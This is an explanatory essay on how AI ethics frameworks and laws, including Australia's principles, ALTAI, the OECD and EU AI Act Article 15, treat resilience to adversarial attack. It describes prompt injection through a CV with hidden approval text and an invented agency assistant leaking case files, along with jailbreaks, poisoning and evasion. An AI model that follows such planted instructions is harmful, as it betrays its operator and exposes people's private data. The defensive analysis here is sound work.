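# Resilience to adversarial attack as a privacy and security requirement for deployed AI systems

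## What the requirement asks and the terms it uses

The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) set out eight voluntary principles for businesses and public bodies that design, develop or use artificial intelligence (AI). Under Principle 4, "Privacy protection and security", an organisation's security measures should include "identification of potential security vulnerabilities, and assurance of resilience to adversarial attacks". An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail or misbehave. For example, someone might hold a photograph up to a face-recognition camera to get through a locked door, or hide an instruction in an email that an automated assistant will read.

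The Australian government's one-sentence summary of Principle 4 covers privacy rights, data protection and data security, but only the longer text mentions attacks. There the government also asks that security measures account for unintended uses and abuse. The principle applies throughout a system's life, so a single test before launch is not enough. The government asks only for "appropriate" measures and doesn't specify an attacker, test or pass mark. Newer Australian guidance has built on the principles since October 2025, but the sentence on attacks is still a concise statement of what other ethics frameworks also ask for.

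### Two duties

Identifying vulnerabilities means probing the system for weaknesses, and a single successful attack, such as one that produces a reply containing a stranger's medical history, proves that a weakness exists. Assurance is an argument that gives an outsider, such as a minister or an auditor, grounds for confidence that the system will withstand attacks, including those nobody has yet tried on it. If testers search for a long time and find nothing, their result supports that argument, but only to the extent that they had the skill, time and imagination of real attackers.

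Assurance cannot mean a guarantee either. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), states that nobody will ever be able to assure complete security against adversaries, because attack techniques keep changing and the known defences have serious limits. If so, an organisation that reads the Australian duty as a promise of safety can never meet it. The Australian Government does not define "assurance", but a workable interpretation is evidence that the system withstands stated attacks from stated attackers well enough for its purpose, together with a plan for the attacks that succeed.

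Both duties fall on people, and under Principle 8 those responsible for each phase of a system's life should be identifiable and accountable for its outcomes. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) advises Australian organisations to record who is accountable for testing their AI systems, including systems from third parties, and to give those people the authority and resources they need. Often a provider, which builds and supplies the system, shares the work with a deployer, which puts it to use. A provider can test a model thoroughly without knowing which files and tools a particular deployer will let it access.

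Programs can do part of the search for failures by generating thousands of attacks and scoring the results. The NCSC lists automated security testing as an option, alongside reviews for which named people are accountable. Red teaming is testing in which people or programs simulate an attacker to find failures. Even when the testing is automated, people are still responsible for deciding which failures matter and for any that the program missed. The NCSC also warns that operators cannot rely on the model itself to detect a jump in its error rate.

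### The basic terms

A *model* is the trained component that takes an input and returns a prediction, a score or a text. An *AI system* is the whole deployed product, which includes one or more models and the data, tools, permissions, filters and interfaces around them. At an office door with face recognition, the model compares two faces. The system also includes the camera, the stored staff photographs, the rule for how close a match must be, and the lock.

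A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can exploit in the system's actual setting. For example, Tuovinen and Halunen explain in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* that an ordinary photograph can deceive basic face-recognition models. This is harmless in an app that sorts holiday pictures, but it is a vulnerability in an office door lock because a burglar could use it to get in. They also cite a Chinese local government's tax system that used face recognition to control access. Attackers hijacked the camera input to get in and took $77 million through fraudulent invoices.

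Specialists do not agree on a definition of an AI vulnerability. Tuovinen and Halunen found, for example, that a public database of AI vulnerabilities included ChatGPT's failure to follow restrictions on its choice of words. Whether such a flaw helps an attacker depends on how the system is used, and they doubt that searching for vulnerabilities without a use in mind achieves much. A provider's list of known model weaknesses is therefore a starting point for a deployer's own search.

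An *adversarial input* is an input someone built to make an AI system behave in a way its operator does not intend. The photograph at the door is an example, but a smudge on the lens that happens to cause the same error is not.

A *threat model* describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, what they can change and how often they can try. For the door, it might describe a stranger who wants to get in, has a picture from social media, knows nothing about the software and gets three attempts before a guard arrives. A former employee with a copy of the model poses a different threat, because she can rehearse at home for as long as she likes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. A "white-box" attacker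 has full knowledge of the model and its training, while a "black-box" attacker has little or none and works through the ordinary interface. Few real attackers know everything, but testers often assume that they do, to see the worst case. The door may be safe against the stranger but not the former employee, so a claim of resilience is hard to assess without a threat model.

*Evasion* means changing an input at the time of use so that a model misjudges it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people made small changes to Facebook posts to get misinformation past the company's automated filters. *Poisoning* means tampering with training data, or with a component used in training, so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, started to produce hate speech after users set out to provoke it. Unlike evasion, poisoning changes the model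 itself, so the damage reaches people who never interacted with the attacker.

Both cases come from Tuovinen and Halunen, who searched six public databases in November 2023 for real events in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused demonstrable harm. Only six events met all their criteria, and another 27 partly met them. They took this as a sign that the problem was still small, but acknowledged that victims may not have disclosed attacks and that their search terms may have missed cases. The count is now nearly three years old, so it is limited evidence about systems that organisations have deployed since.

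*Prompt injection* is an attack on large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker places instructions in content that the model reads, so that it follows them instead of those from its operator or user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains hidden text instructing the model to approve the candidate, and the model does so. The candidate had no access to the recruiter's system and only had to write a document that the system would later read.

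A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce something its safeguards should make it refuse, such as working malware from a public chatbot. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, whereas in prompt injection the user is often the victim, as the recruiter was. Some would not count a jailbreak as a vulnerability. Tuovinen and Halunen describe the view that misuse is part of the nature of a general-purpose tool, and that safeguards are only arbitrary limits on what it does. That view is of little help to someone working under the Australian principle, which also covers measures against "potential abuse risks".

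A *privacy attack* extracts or infers information about the people or data behind a model. Suppose a clinic trains a model on the records of its HIV patients and lets outsiders query it. An attacker who can work out from its answers that one man's record was in the training data has learned his diagnosis. Vassilev and colleagues call this membership inference. Other privacy attacks reconstruct the training data or recover passages of it word for word. The categories of attack overlap because some describe a method and others a result. For example, a prompt injection that makes an assistant reveal a client's address is also a breach of privacy. This overlap is one good reason for a single principle to cover both privacy and security.

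### Robustness, security and resilience

*Robustness* is how well a system keeps its intended behaviour when its inputs change. A driverless car lacks robustness if its camera stops detecting pedestrians in fog, even though nobody has attacked it. Its engineers can collect footage from foggy days, measure how often recognition fails, and expect next winter's fog to be much the same.

*Adversarial robustness* concerns changes chosen by an attacker, such as stickers placed on a stop sign, and is therefore a matter of security. Tuovinen and Halunen recount that researchers showed in 2018 that fairly subtle physical alterations to road signs could confuse the models that classify them while leaving the signs legible to people. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines a secure system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through protection against unauthorised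 access and use. Average performance, which is a useful measure of robustness to fog, is of little use here because an attacker does not pick alterations at random. An attacker looks for one that works and can then use it on many stop signs.

In a third case, an office assistant reads a planted instruction and starts to forward internal documents, but its permissions confine it to one folder and a monitor flags the unusual traffic. Staff disconnect the assistant, delete the planted text and get the assistant running again by the afternoon. The attack succeeded, but the system still showed *resilience*, which is the ability to resist an attack, limit its damage and recover from it.

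Definitions of resilience vary. NIST calls a system resilient if it can withstand adverse events or degrade safely, but also describes resilience as the return to normal function afterwards. It treats resilience as one part of security. The Australian phrase "resilience to adversarial attacks" suggests withstanding more than recovering. A broad definition that covers both is more useful to a deployer because it admits more kinds of evidence, including how often attacks succeed, how far a successful attack can reach, and how long repairs take.

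### Why ordinary software security does not cover the matter

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre explains that in conventional software, developers write all the logic that governs what a program does. With AI, they set an objective, choose a dataset and run a learning algorithm, and the behaviour results from that process. This difference determines how developers can fix a flaw.

SQL injection, a well-known attack on websites, shows the conventional case. A site takes the text that a visitor types into a form and inserts it into a database command. An attacker types text that the database treats as part of the command, and may steal the whole database. The fault is in the code that mixes the visitor's text with the command. Programmers can fix it by passing the two separately in a parameterised query, so that the database engine never interprets the visitor's text as an instruction.

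A language model has no such place to make a fix. It receives the operator's instructions and the stranger's CV as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark the outside text as data, train the model to give priority to genuine instructions, or add a detector for suspicious content. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He offers no proof, but in his expert judgement it is quite possible that prompt injection will never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. He advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

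Image classifiers have a similar problem. When a car misreads a stop sign with stickers on it, the error comes from numerical values set during training, which also produce the correct answers, rather than from a line of code someone wrote. More training on altered signs may remove that error but leave others that no one has found. Vassilev and colleagues compare machine learning with modern cryptography, where mathematicians can often prove a method secure under certain conditions. No comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine learning algorithms. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

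Deployed AI systems still need ordinary security. One of the six incidents that Tuovinen and Halunen found was a conventional software supply-chain attack, in which a malicious program replaced a component used by PyTorch, a popular machine learning library. Installing a clean copy of the component fixes this. The NCSC likewise wants developers to read its principles alongside normal good practice. But the UK government wrote its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) because it thought normal practice insufficient by itself, citing data poisoning and indirect prompt injection (the kind in the CV example) among its reasons. Much of the software around a model is also ordinary code. If an assistant can open every file in an organisation when it needs only one, a programmer can restrict its access in the usual way, whatever the model's own weaknesses.

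### An invented example: the agency assistant

In this invented example, a public agency's AI assistant reads 50,000 incoming messages a year, looks up personal case files and sends replies. Of those messages, 200 are hostile, or about four a week. A real agency would not know that number, since it can count only the attacks it notices.

The agency is the deployer, and it obtained the language model from a provider. The AI system consists of that model, the inbox, the connection to the case files, the means of sending replies and the permissions that govern them all. In a simple threat model, the attacker is an outsider who wants to read somebody else's file. He cannot see inside the system, but he controls every word of his own message and can write again under another name. His obvious method is prompt injection. He hides an instruction in what looks like a routine enquiry, and if the assistant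 follows it, the assistant sends him the file in its reply.

To find vulnerabilities, the agency's staff or hired testers would send such messages themselves, ideally to a copy of the system that holds fictitious files. They would first measure the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that reach their goal under a stated threat model and number of attempts. (For a classifier, the usual measure is *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit.) If the agency then installed a filter, repeating the old messages would reveal little about how well it stops new ones. The testers would need an *adaptive attack*, one they design or adjust to get past that particular defence, because the outsider who wants the file will also change his wording when his first message fails.

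Whatever defences the agency installs, some risk will remain, called the *residual risk*. If one hostile message in a hundred still works, there will be two successful attacks a year, and each may expose a person's case file to someone who was looking for it. Before deciding whether to run the assistant at that level of risk, the head of the agency has to find out whether one in a hundred is the right figure.

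## How ethics frameworks state the requirement and where they place it

Ethics frameworks differ in how much they require. Some name particular attacks, while others require only that a system be secure. They also place the requirement under different headings, such as safety, prudence, human rights or privacy, and the heading affects whose injury a tester will look for.

### The wording of six frameworks

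The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a group of experts that the European Commission appointed to advise it on AI, have the most detailed wording. The second of their seven requirements, technical robustness and safety, extends to people or machines that may interact with a system "in an adversarial manner". Resilience to attack is the first of that requirement's four parts.

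A year later, the High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final version of its self-assessment questions for organisations, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). Of the six frameworks, it is the closest to a set of instructions for a security tester. An organisation has to consider how exposed its system is to cyber-attack and whether it has thought about data poisoning, evasion and model inversion. It also has to answer the question "Did you red-team/pentest the system?" (A pentest, or penetration test, is an authorised attempt to break in.) Further questions cover security certificates, how long users will receive security updates, and how the organisation will detect changes to the system large enough to need a new review.

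Most of these questions can be answered yes or no. An organisation could answer yes after an afternoon of amateur red teaming or after six weeks of specialist work, and the list has no question about how many attacks succeeded. The group recommends a multidisciplinary team, but its examples of members, who include data scientists, procurement officers and lawyers, do not include security testers. It also states that using the list does not guarantee that a system meets the seven requirements. The list may well help an organisation notice an attack it had overlooked, but a completed copy is weak evidence of resilience.

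In the question on attacks, the group defines model inversion as inferring the model's parameters, the numerical values that training produces. Specialists usually call that model extraction, and use "model inversion" for reconstructing information about the training data. Because extraction harms the model's owner while inversion exposes the people in the data, an organisation that follows the wording of the question could answer it honestly without ever checking for leaks of personal data.

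The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* is much broader. Ministers of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the current text in the *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions now endorse the principles, including the European Union. Under Principle 1.4, systems should function appropriately "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions" and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk. The OECD asks for continual risk assessment and for records of the data that let people trace what went wrong, but it does not name any type of attack or ask for adversarial testing.

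The OECD addresses recovery by saying that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The words "foreseeable" and "unreasonable" are difficult to apply. The OECD says that existing law, such as consumer protection, already identifies unreasonable safety risks, but it leaves governments to determine how far that law applies to AI. A published attack is hard to call unforeseeable, so on a natural reading the duty grows as researchers publish more attacks, and a deployer that assessed misuse in 2024 and never reassessed it would fall short.

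The remaining four frameworks are briefer on the point, and Tuovinen and Halunen compare their wording. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats security as avoiding "vulnerabilities to attack", but its principle prescribes no test. The Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, call for systems to be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", and verifiably so where feasible, but do not explain what "safe" or "secure" means.

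The Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) places the requirement under prudence. Systems must meet strict requirements for reliability, security and integrity, and developers must protect the confidentiality of personal data. The declaration also calls for tests before a system reaches the market, but does not specify simulated attacks. The 2017 version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' professional association IEEE, covers safety and security under human rights, and adversarial attacks under awareness of misuse. It also describes "gaming", which means exploiting a system's learned behaviour to trigger responses the deployer did not intend.

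These differences matter to anyone who has to show compliance. A company could read the Asilomar wording as covering only passwords and firewalls. UNESCO's wording rules out that reading, but the company would still have to learn elsewhere which attacks to test and how thoroughly. Of the six frameworks, only the expert group's list includes a direct question about whether an organisation has had its system tested by attacking it. None of the six mentions prompt injection, and five predate the term.

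### What reviews of many frameworks found

Six documents are a small sample of a large literature. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), analysed 84 documents and identified eleven values. Transparency came up most often, followed by justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy. Security is not among the eleven and, as Tuovinen and Halunen point out, appears only in the detailed discussion of non-maleficence and privacy.

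Other reviews gave the requirement more prominence. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) compared 36 documents and sorted their contents into eight themes. One theme combined safety and security, and 81 per cent of the documents touched on it, compared with 97 per cent for privacy. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) listed security separately among the eleven principles that the most countries share.

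The reviews differ more in method than in the material they cover. Tidjon and Khomh collected 100 documents and websites published between 2016 and 2022, and counted keywords in statements of principle from 29 countries. They counted any word containing "secur" as security. India's government has a principle called "privacy & security", and New Zealand's AI Forum has one called "Reliability, Security and Privacy", so both add to the security count even though neither gives security its own heading. A keyword count also cannot distinguish between meanings of the word. One Chilean principle joins well-being, human rights and security, and may well refer to the security of people rather than of software.

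Jobin and colleagues instead asked which underlying values the documents express. A writer who requires a system to be secure to keep patients' records confidential expresses the value of privacy, and the synthesis reflects that. Both results can be correct because many frameworks mention security, but usually as part of something else. A missing security heading therefore does not prove that a framework's writers ignored attacks.

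### What the placement changes

The heading under which a framework places resilience to attack implies whom the requirement protects. Under privacy, it protects the people whose data the system holds, and under safety, anyone the system can harm. Security in the traditional sense protects the operator's own assets. Tuovinen and Halunen contrast this with the ethics frameworks, whose writers treat security, at least implicitly, as something the deployer owes to the people a system affects. A single defence often protects all of these parties, but not always.

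If the driverless car's sign classifier learned from photographs of road signs and holds no personal data, someone who treats resilience purely as a privacy matter has nobody to protect and no reason to check whether stickers can make the car miss a stop sign. European data protection law has a similar limit. PANELFIT's *Resilience to attack and security*, guidance from a European research project, explains that Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires appropriate security measures from those who process personal data. It advises that all information systems should aim for resilience, but the GDPR's duties generally apply only where there is personal data. It adds that many practical systems personalise their results, and so process personal data at some point. The GDPR would apply to a car that stored footage of pedestrians, but only because of the footage.

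If resilience is treated as a safety requirement, the duty protects the pedestrian at the crossing, as well as the passengers and other drivers. The operator's view of security fits this case badly, because the person with the stickers alters only a sign that belongs to the local council and never touches the car, its software or the manufacturer's network. A manufacturer that watches for intrusions into its own property may notice nothing until there is a crash. It might also spend heavily to stop a competitor from copying the model, although a copied model does not in itself endanger anyone on the road.

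A chatbot that leaks a case file fails under every heading, but the seriousness of the failure varies from one heading to another. In the invented example, the agency has leaked one file among thousands and owes an awkward apology, but the leak may be a disaster for the person in the file. If the file contains the new address of a woman who has left a violent husband, the breach of privacy also threatens her life.

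The heading can change the measured result as well. Suppose the agency's testers send 200 hostile messages to a copy of the assistant. Two extract somebody's file, six make the assistant send a false notice to another citizen, and twelve only run up the agency's computing bill. If only leaks count as success, the attack success rate is 2 in 200, or 1 per cent. If harm to any member of the public counts, it is 8 in 200, or 4 per cent. If harm to the agency also counts, it is 20 in 200, or 10 per cent. All three figures are correct, but a minister who sees only the first will think the system much more resistant than a minister who sees only the last.

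The Australian sentence on attacks is not strictly a privacy duty, since it is not limited to personal data. Even Australian specialists do not all place resistance to attack under the same principle. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) includes resistance to adversarial attacks among its several definitions of robustness. It matches robustness to reliability in the Australian list, and so places it under Principle 5, "Reliability and safety", rather than Principle 4. If a privacy officer is responsible for Principle 4 and engineers for Principle 5, each could assume that the other is doing the testing. One remedy is to name the people at risk in the threat model, alongside the attacker, so that testing no longer depends on which principle covers the requirement.

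### Security as a precondition

Tuovinen and Halunen place security more broadly, as a prerequisite for several ethics principles, perhaps all of them, rather than as a principle itself. Their argument begins with the range of principles an attack can violate. For example, someone who poisons the training data of a recruitment model could make it reject qualified women. That attack would make the system unfair without exposing private information or physically injuring anyone. If attacks can undermine fairness as easily as privacy or safety, an organisation needs security to uphold any of them.

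A secure model can still be unjust, however. An employer could build a recruitment model that discriminates against women from the start and then protect it perfectly from outsiders. On this view, security matters ethically only because of what it protects, which is a good reason for Jobin and colleagues to have left it off their list of values.

A model with weaknesses that nobody exploits can still treat every applicant fairly, so security is not strictly necessary for fairness. And if fairness required complete security, which the NCSC says nobody can assure, no system could be fair. The argument for security works better as a claim about reliance. If any outsider with a little skill can make a system unfair, applicants have no good reason to trust that it will stay fair, even if it has been fair so far. How much security they need depends on who might want to interfere and what would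 happen if they did.

A precondition may get less attention than a principle. Managers assign staff and money to the headings in a framework, so a duty that has no heading can end up with nobody responsible for it. Tuovinen and Halunen's view partly addresses this problem. If security is a condition of fairness, then an organisation that has promised fairness must look for poisoning, whether or not its framework mentions attacks. Their view also explains the duty to test the sign classifier, which follows from the safety of pedestrians and doesn't depend on personal data. But readers have to infer these duties, and an auditor will find an explicit sentence like Australia's easier to enforce.

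### Conflicts with transparency and fairness

Tuovinen and Halunen deny that more security is always better, though it might seem so if security were only a means to other principles. Their first example is explanation. They cite Spartalis, Semertzidis and Daras (2024), who report that methods for explaining an AI system's decisions make it more susceptible to attack. Some of these attacks degrade the system's performance, and others infer sensitive information.

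Suppose a bank tells a customer that its fraud filter blocked her payment because it was over $900 and went to an account less than a week old. An honest customer can use this explanation to correct a mistake, but a fraudster can use it to send $890 to an account he opened last month. The more exactly an explanation identifies what drove the decision, the fewer guesses an attacker needs. An explanation that compares the decision with past cases may also reveal something about the people in those cases.

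Sanderson and colleagues suggest that designers decide to whom a system should be transparent and what each audience should learn. The bank could give its auditor full access, give customers the reasons for decisions about them, and publish only a general description. This helps, but the fraudster is also a customer, so he would get explanations too. Withholding them would only mean he needs more attempts, since black-box attackers can learn a good deal by probing a system and watching what it does.

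Tuovinen and Halunen hesitate to call this a trade-off and describe it more as a reminder that a system with explanations needs particular care in its defences. That seems right where an explanation only speeds up an attack that the system should withstand anyway. If the fraud filter works only while nobody knows the $900 rule, the rule was a weak defence before the bank explained it. Computer security specialists call reliance on such secrets "security by obscurity" and have long distrusted it. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) applies to AI that field's experience with openness and with the interests that weigh against it.

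The paper's case study is anonymisation, the removal of identifying details from data. Sanderson and colleagues note that people with enough data from other sources may still be able to identify individuals in anonymised data. Keeping the anonymisation method secret would not fix that weakness, and fewer people would be able to discover it. The parallel with AI is imperfect, though, and *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* also covers ways in which modern AI differs from other security-critical systems. One difference may be how fully flaws can be repaired. Openness helps in ordinary software partly because whoever learns of a flaw can often fix it, whereas David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix. Organisations therefore have reason to be careful about when and to whom they release the details of a working attack. This does not justify hiding the reasons for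 a decision from the person it affects, who under the Australian principles should also be able to challenge it.

Sanderson and colleagues report that making a model resistant to adversarial attacks can reduce fairness between groups, even when each group is equally represented in the training data, and can widen existing gaps in accuracy. This kind of training may raise average accuracy when the training set is small, because it stops the model from learning the quirks of a few examples, but it is likely to lower accuracy when the set is larger. They found a similar pattern with differential privacy, which adds noise to protect individuals' data. The overall loss of accuracy is typically minor, but the loss for minorities can be considerably greater.

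Making a system more robust can also make it fairer. Some text classifiers became fairer when their developers made them robust to word substitutions, so that a filter for abusive comments would give the same verdict if a comment mentioned a different gender. Developers therefore need to measure how a defence affects each group. An agency that hardened a face-recognition system and reported only the average result could miss that the system had become worse at recognising darker-skinned women, for whom face recognition has had notably low accuracy.

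### People who evade a system to protect themselves

Transparency and fairness conflict with security as a side effect, but in face recognition the conflict can be the purpose of the attack. Tuovinen and Halunen describe several ways to defeat face recognition systems, including 3D-printed spectacle frames and stickers on a hat or on the face. Like the stickers on the stop sign, these exploit the model's weaknesses while leaving the face in view. Under the Australian principle, they are adversarial attacks, and a deployer should assure resilience to them.

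But the wearer may be an ordinary person who does not want a street camera to record where she goes. She never agreed to have her data collected, and she wears the frames to opt out. She is then both the attacker and the person whom a privacy principle protects. The conflict arises within Principle 4, which covers both privacy rights and resilience to attacks.

The operator can reasonably reply that if a legitimate authority runs the cameras under democratic supervision, deliberately confusing them could count as a malicious act, because it weakens a system the public chose through its representatives. The frames also work as well for a fugitive as for a shopper, and the model cannot distinguish between them, so an operator who leaves the weakness in place for the shopper's sake also lets the fugitive exploit it.

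Tuovinen and Halunen leave the question open, but they hold that someone with no criminal purpose can argue that she is enforcing a fundamental right. Her argument is stronger if she has no other way to refuse, such as a legal right that works in practice. Its strength also depends on what the cameras are for. A person who wears the frames to get through someone else's office door is hardly defending her own privacy, even though she may be using the same frames and exploiting the same weakness in the model as she would in the street.

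Nightshade, a tool for artists, raises the same question about poisoning. Shan and colleagues (2024) designed it to interfere with models that generate images from text. Artists use it to alter their pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong things. Shan and colleagues present it as a way to protect intellectual property and to correct an imbalance of power, since developers who collect pictures from the internet can ignore requests not to use them without facing consequences. Tuovinen and Halunen call the law on such collection a grey area and add that artists have no obligation to cooperate even if it is lawful.

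A developer could answer that poisoning harms bystanders. The spectacle frames hide one face, but a poisoned model may give bad results to thousands of users who took nothing from an artist. The artist can reply that the developer chose to train on the pictures without permission and could have avoided the damage by leaving them out. This reply is persuasive against a developer who ignored a clear refusal, but less so if those harmed are, say, patients of a clinic that bought the model in good faith.

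A deployer should still run the test. An operator of street cameras needs to know how often the frames fool the system, if only to avoid relying on a wrong match. How to respond to the result is a separate decision. If most of the people who try to evade a system are those it was supposed to serve, a stronger model may be the wrong remedy, and the operator should first ask whether the system should collect their faces at all.

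## What standards and laws require as proof

An auditor can check whether somebody ran a test, kept the results and signed them off, but will find it much harder to check whether a system is resilient enough, and most ethics frameworks give little help. Since 2019, governments and standards bodies have been turning the broad principle of resilience into narrower duties, with named attacks, required documents and, in the European Union, a binding law. These duties make compliance easier to judge, but they cover only the systems and organisations that their drafters chose to include, while a principle can cover any attack on any system.

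### Australia

In October 2025, Australia's National Artificial Intelligence Centre published voluntary guidance as the first update of the country's Voluntary AI Safety Standard. The guidance condensed ten "guardrails" into six practices and extended them from deployers to developers. It advises developers of general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots, which can do many kinds of task) to run more demanding safety evaluations as their models become more capable. Its examples include testing for jailbreaks and "comprehensive red teaming". Because these are only examples, a developer could evaluate its model's knowledge of chemical weapons, never attack the model's safeguards, and still claim to have followed the practice.

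The advice to deployers is easier to check. They should set acceptance criteria that reflect the intended use and its risks, and test the system against them before deployment. If the provider did the testing, the deployer should ask for the methods and results and compare them with its own criteria. The person accountable for the system should then authorise deployment in writing, with reasons based on the tests. Afterwards, the deployer should monitor the system for leaks of personal information.

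Before it tests the assistant, the agency in the invented example would have to write down how many hostile messages may succeed. The Centre doesn't suggest a figure, so the agency could choose a very lenient one. But the figure would be on file next to the name of the person who accepted it, and a minister or journalist could ask why.

Few organisations seem to do even this much. The Centre cites a 2025 survey in which 78 per cent of respondents agreed with statements about the ethical performance of AI, but only 29 per cent had put the relevant practices in place. The Centre also lists general laws that may apply to an insecure AI system whether or not its owner follows the guidance, including directors' duties, negligence and the privacy laws, which require reasonable steps to protect personal information. These laws are binding, but a court or regulator decides only afterwards what was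 reasonable.

The Australian Government sets more exact criteria for its own agencies in its AI technical standard of July 2025. The Australian Government Architecture, a catalogue of digital policies and standards, describes the standard as a way to turn the ethics principles into technical requirements. The standard separates what agencies "must" do from what they "should" do. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28*, agencies must test safety measures with incorrect or harmful inputs. They should also carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to break the security and privacy measures (criterion 104). The statement's examples of attacks are poisoning, backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training), evasion, and reverse engineering of the model and its data. Under *Statement 29*, agencies must test the entire AI system for "well-known vulnerabilities"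 (criterion 107).

The compulsory test therefore covers only weaknesses that others have already found, and searching for new ones is just a recommendation. This is a sensible minimum for conventional software, where a tester can compare the installed components with public lists of flaws. With language models, it is less clear what counts as well known. Prompt injection as a type of attack certainly does, so an agency with an email assistant would find it hard to argue that criterion 107 allows it to skip the subject. However, the agency could send ten published attack messages, see them all fail, and record a pass, even though the outsider in the example will write a new one. Only criterion 104 properly covers new attacks, and an agency can decline to follow it.

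Although the standard uses the word "must", the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) only "encouraged" agencies to begin applying it on its release.

In June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency added guidance on agents, AI systems that plan tasks and take actions with limited human involvement. Its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* keeps every criterion of the original standard. Adversarial testing under criterion 104 therefore remains a "should" for agents, although a planted instruction can do more damage when the system can act on it. Some of the new duties would limit that damage. Agencies must assign human accountability for decisions that result from agents, and they must not go beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed that data quality, governance and security suit the agent's level of autonomy. Digital Watch's *Australia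 issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* summarises further advice on monitoring which tools and authorisations an agent uses, and on being able to roll back a system. These measures mostly concern containment and recovery, and the summary does not mention adversarial testing.

### Which systems the European AI Act covers, and from when

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) is a regulation, so it binds companies directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. This duty falls on providers. Deployers must separately take technical and organisational measures to ensure they use the system according to its instructions. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck,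 2025) examines what Article 15 means for people who build and test such systems.

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device or a toy, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights in a listed area such as education, employment or law enforcement. These categories depend on what the system is for, not on how easily someone can attack it. If the agency's assistant only answers enquiries, Article 15 may well not cover it, even though a single hidden instruction could make it send out a stranger's case file. It would be much more likely to be covered if it helped decide who receives a benefit.

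The driverless car's sign classifier is also mostly outside the Act's direct scope, because vehicles have their own EU legislation. The EU plans to add requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 to such sector-specific laws.

Article 15 does not yet apply. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for those tied to regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late.

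Systems already on the market before those dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers can keep selling new units of the same model. Such exemptions are normal in product law, but an unchanged AI system can become easier to attack as researchers publish new methods. The exemption might also discourage providers from fixing weaknesses if they fear that thoroughly redesigning a system's defences would count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

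### Accidents and attacks in Article 15

Paragraph 4 of Article 15 deals with accidents. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include back-up plans. If a system continues to learn in use, providers must also address feedback loops, in which its outputs distort the data it learns from next.

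Paragraph 5 requires systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The required measures cover preventing, detecting, responding to and controlling attacks, so the requirement includes recovery as well as resistance. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks (those that extract information about the training data or the model) and "model flaws".

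The list is not exhaustive, and it omits prompt injection. A hidden instruction in an email still fits the general wording well, since a third party uses it to alter the system's outputs. A jailbreak fits slightly less well because the attacker may be a paying customer authorised by the provider to use the system. Nolte and colleagues nevertheless place jailbreaks under cybersecurity, as a form of misuse that bypasses safety constraints.

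The law distinguishes "AI-specific vulnerabilities" from other vulnerabilities without defining either. Nolte and colleagues propose testing whether a weakness would disappear if the AI model were replaced with a program that follows rules written by people. By this test, an assistant's tendency to obey hidden instructions is AI-specific, because a rule-based program would treat the words as text to file. If the assistant's account can open all the agency's case files, that weakness is an ordinary one, because it would remain after the replacement. The test helps divide work between machine learning specialists and other security staff. In the agency's case, both weaknesses contribute to the leak, and fixing either would reduce the harm.

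### Four difficulties in applying Article 15

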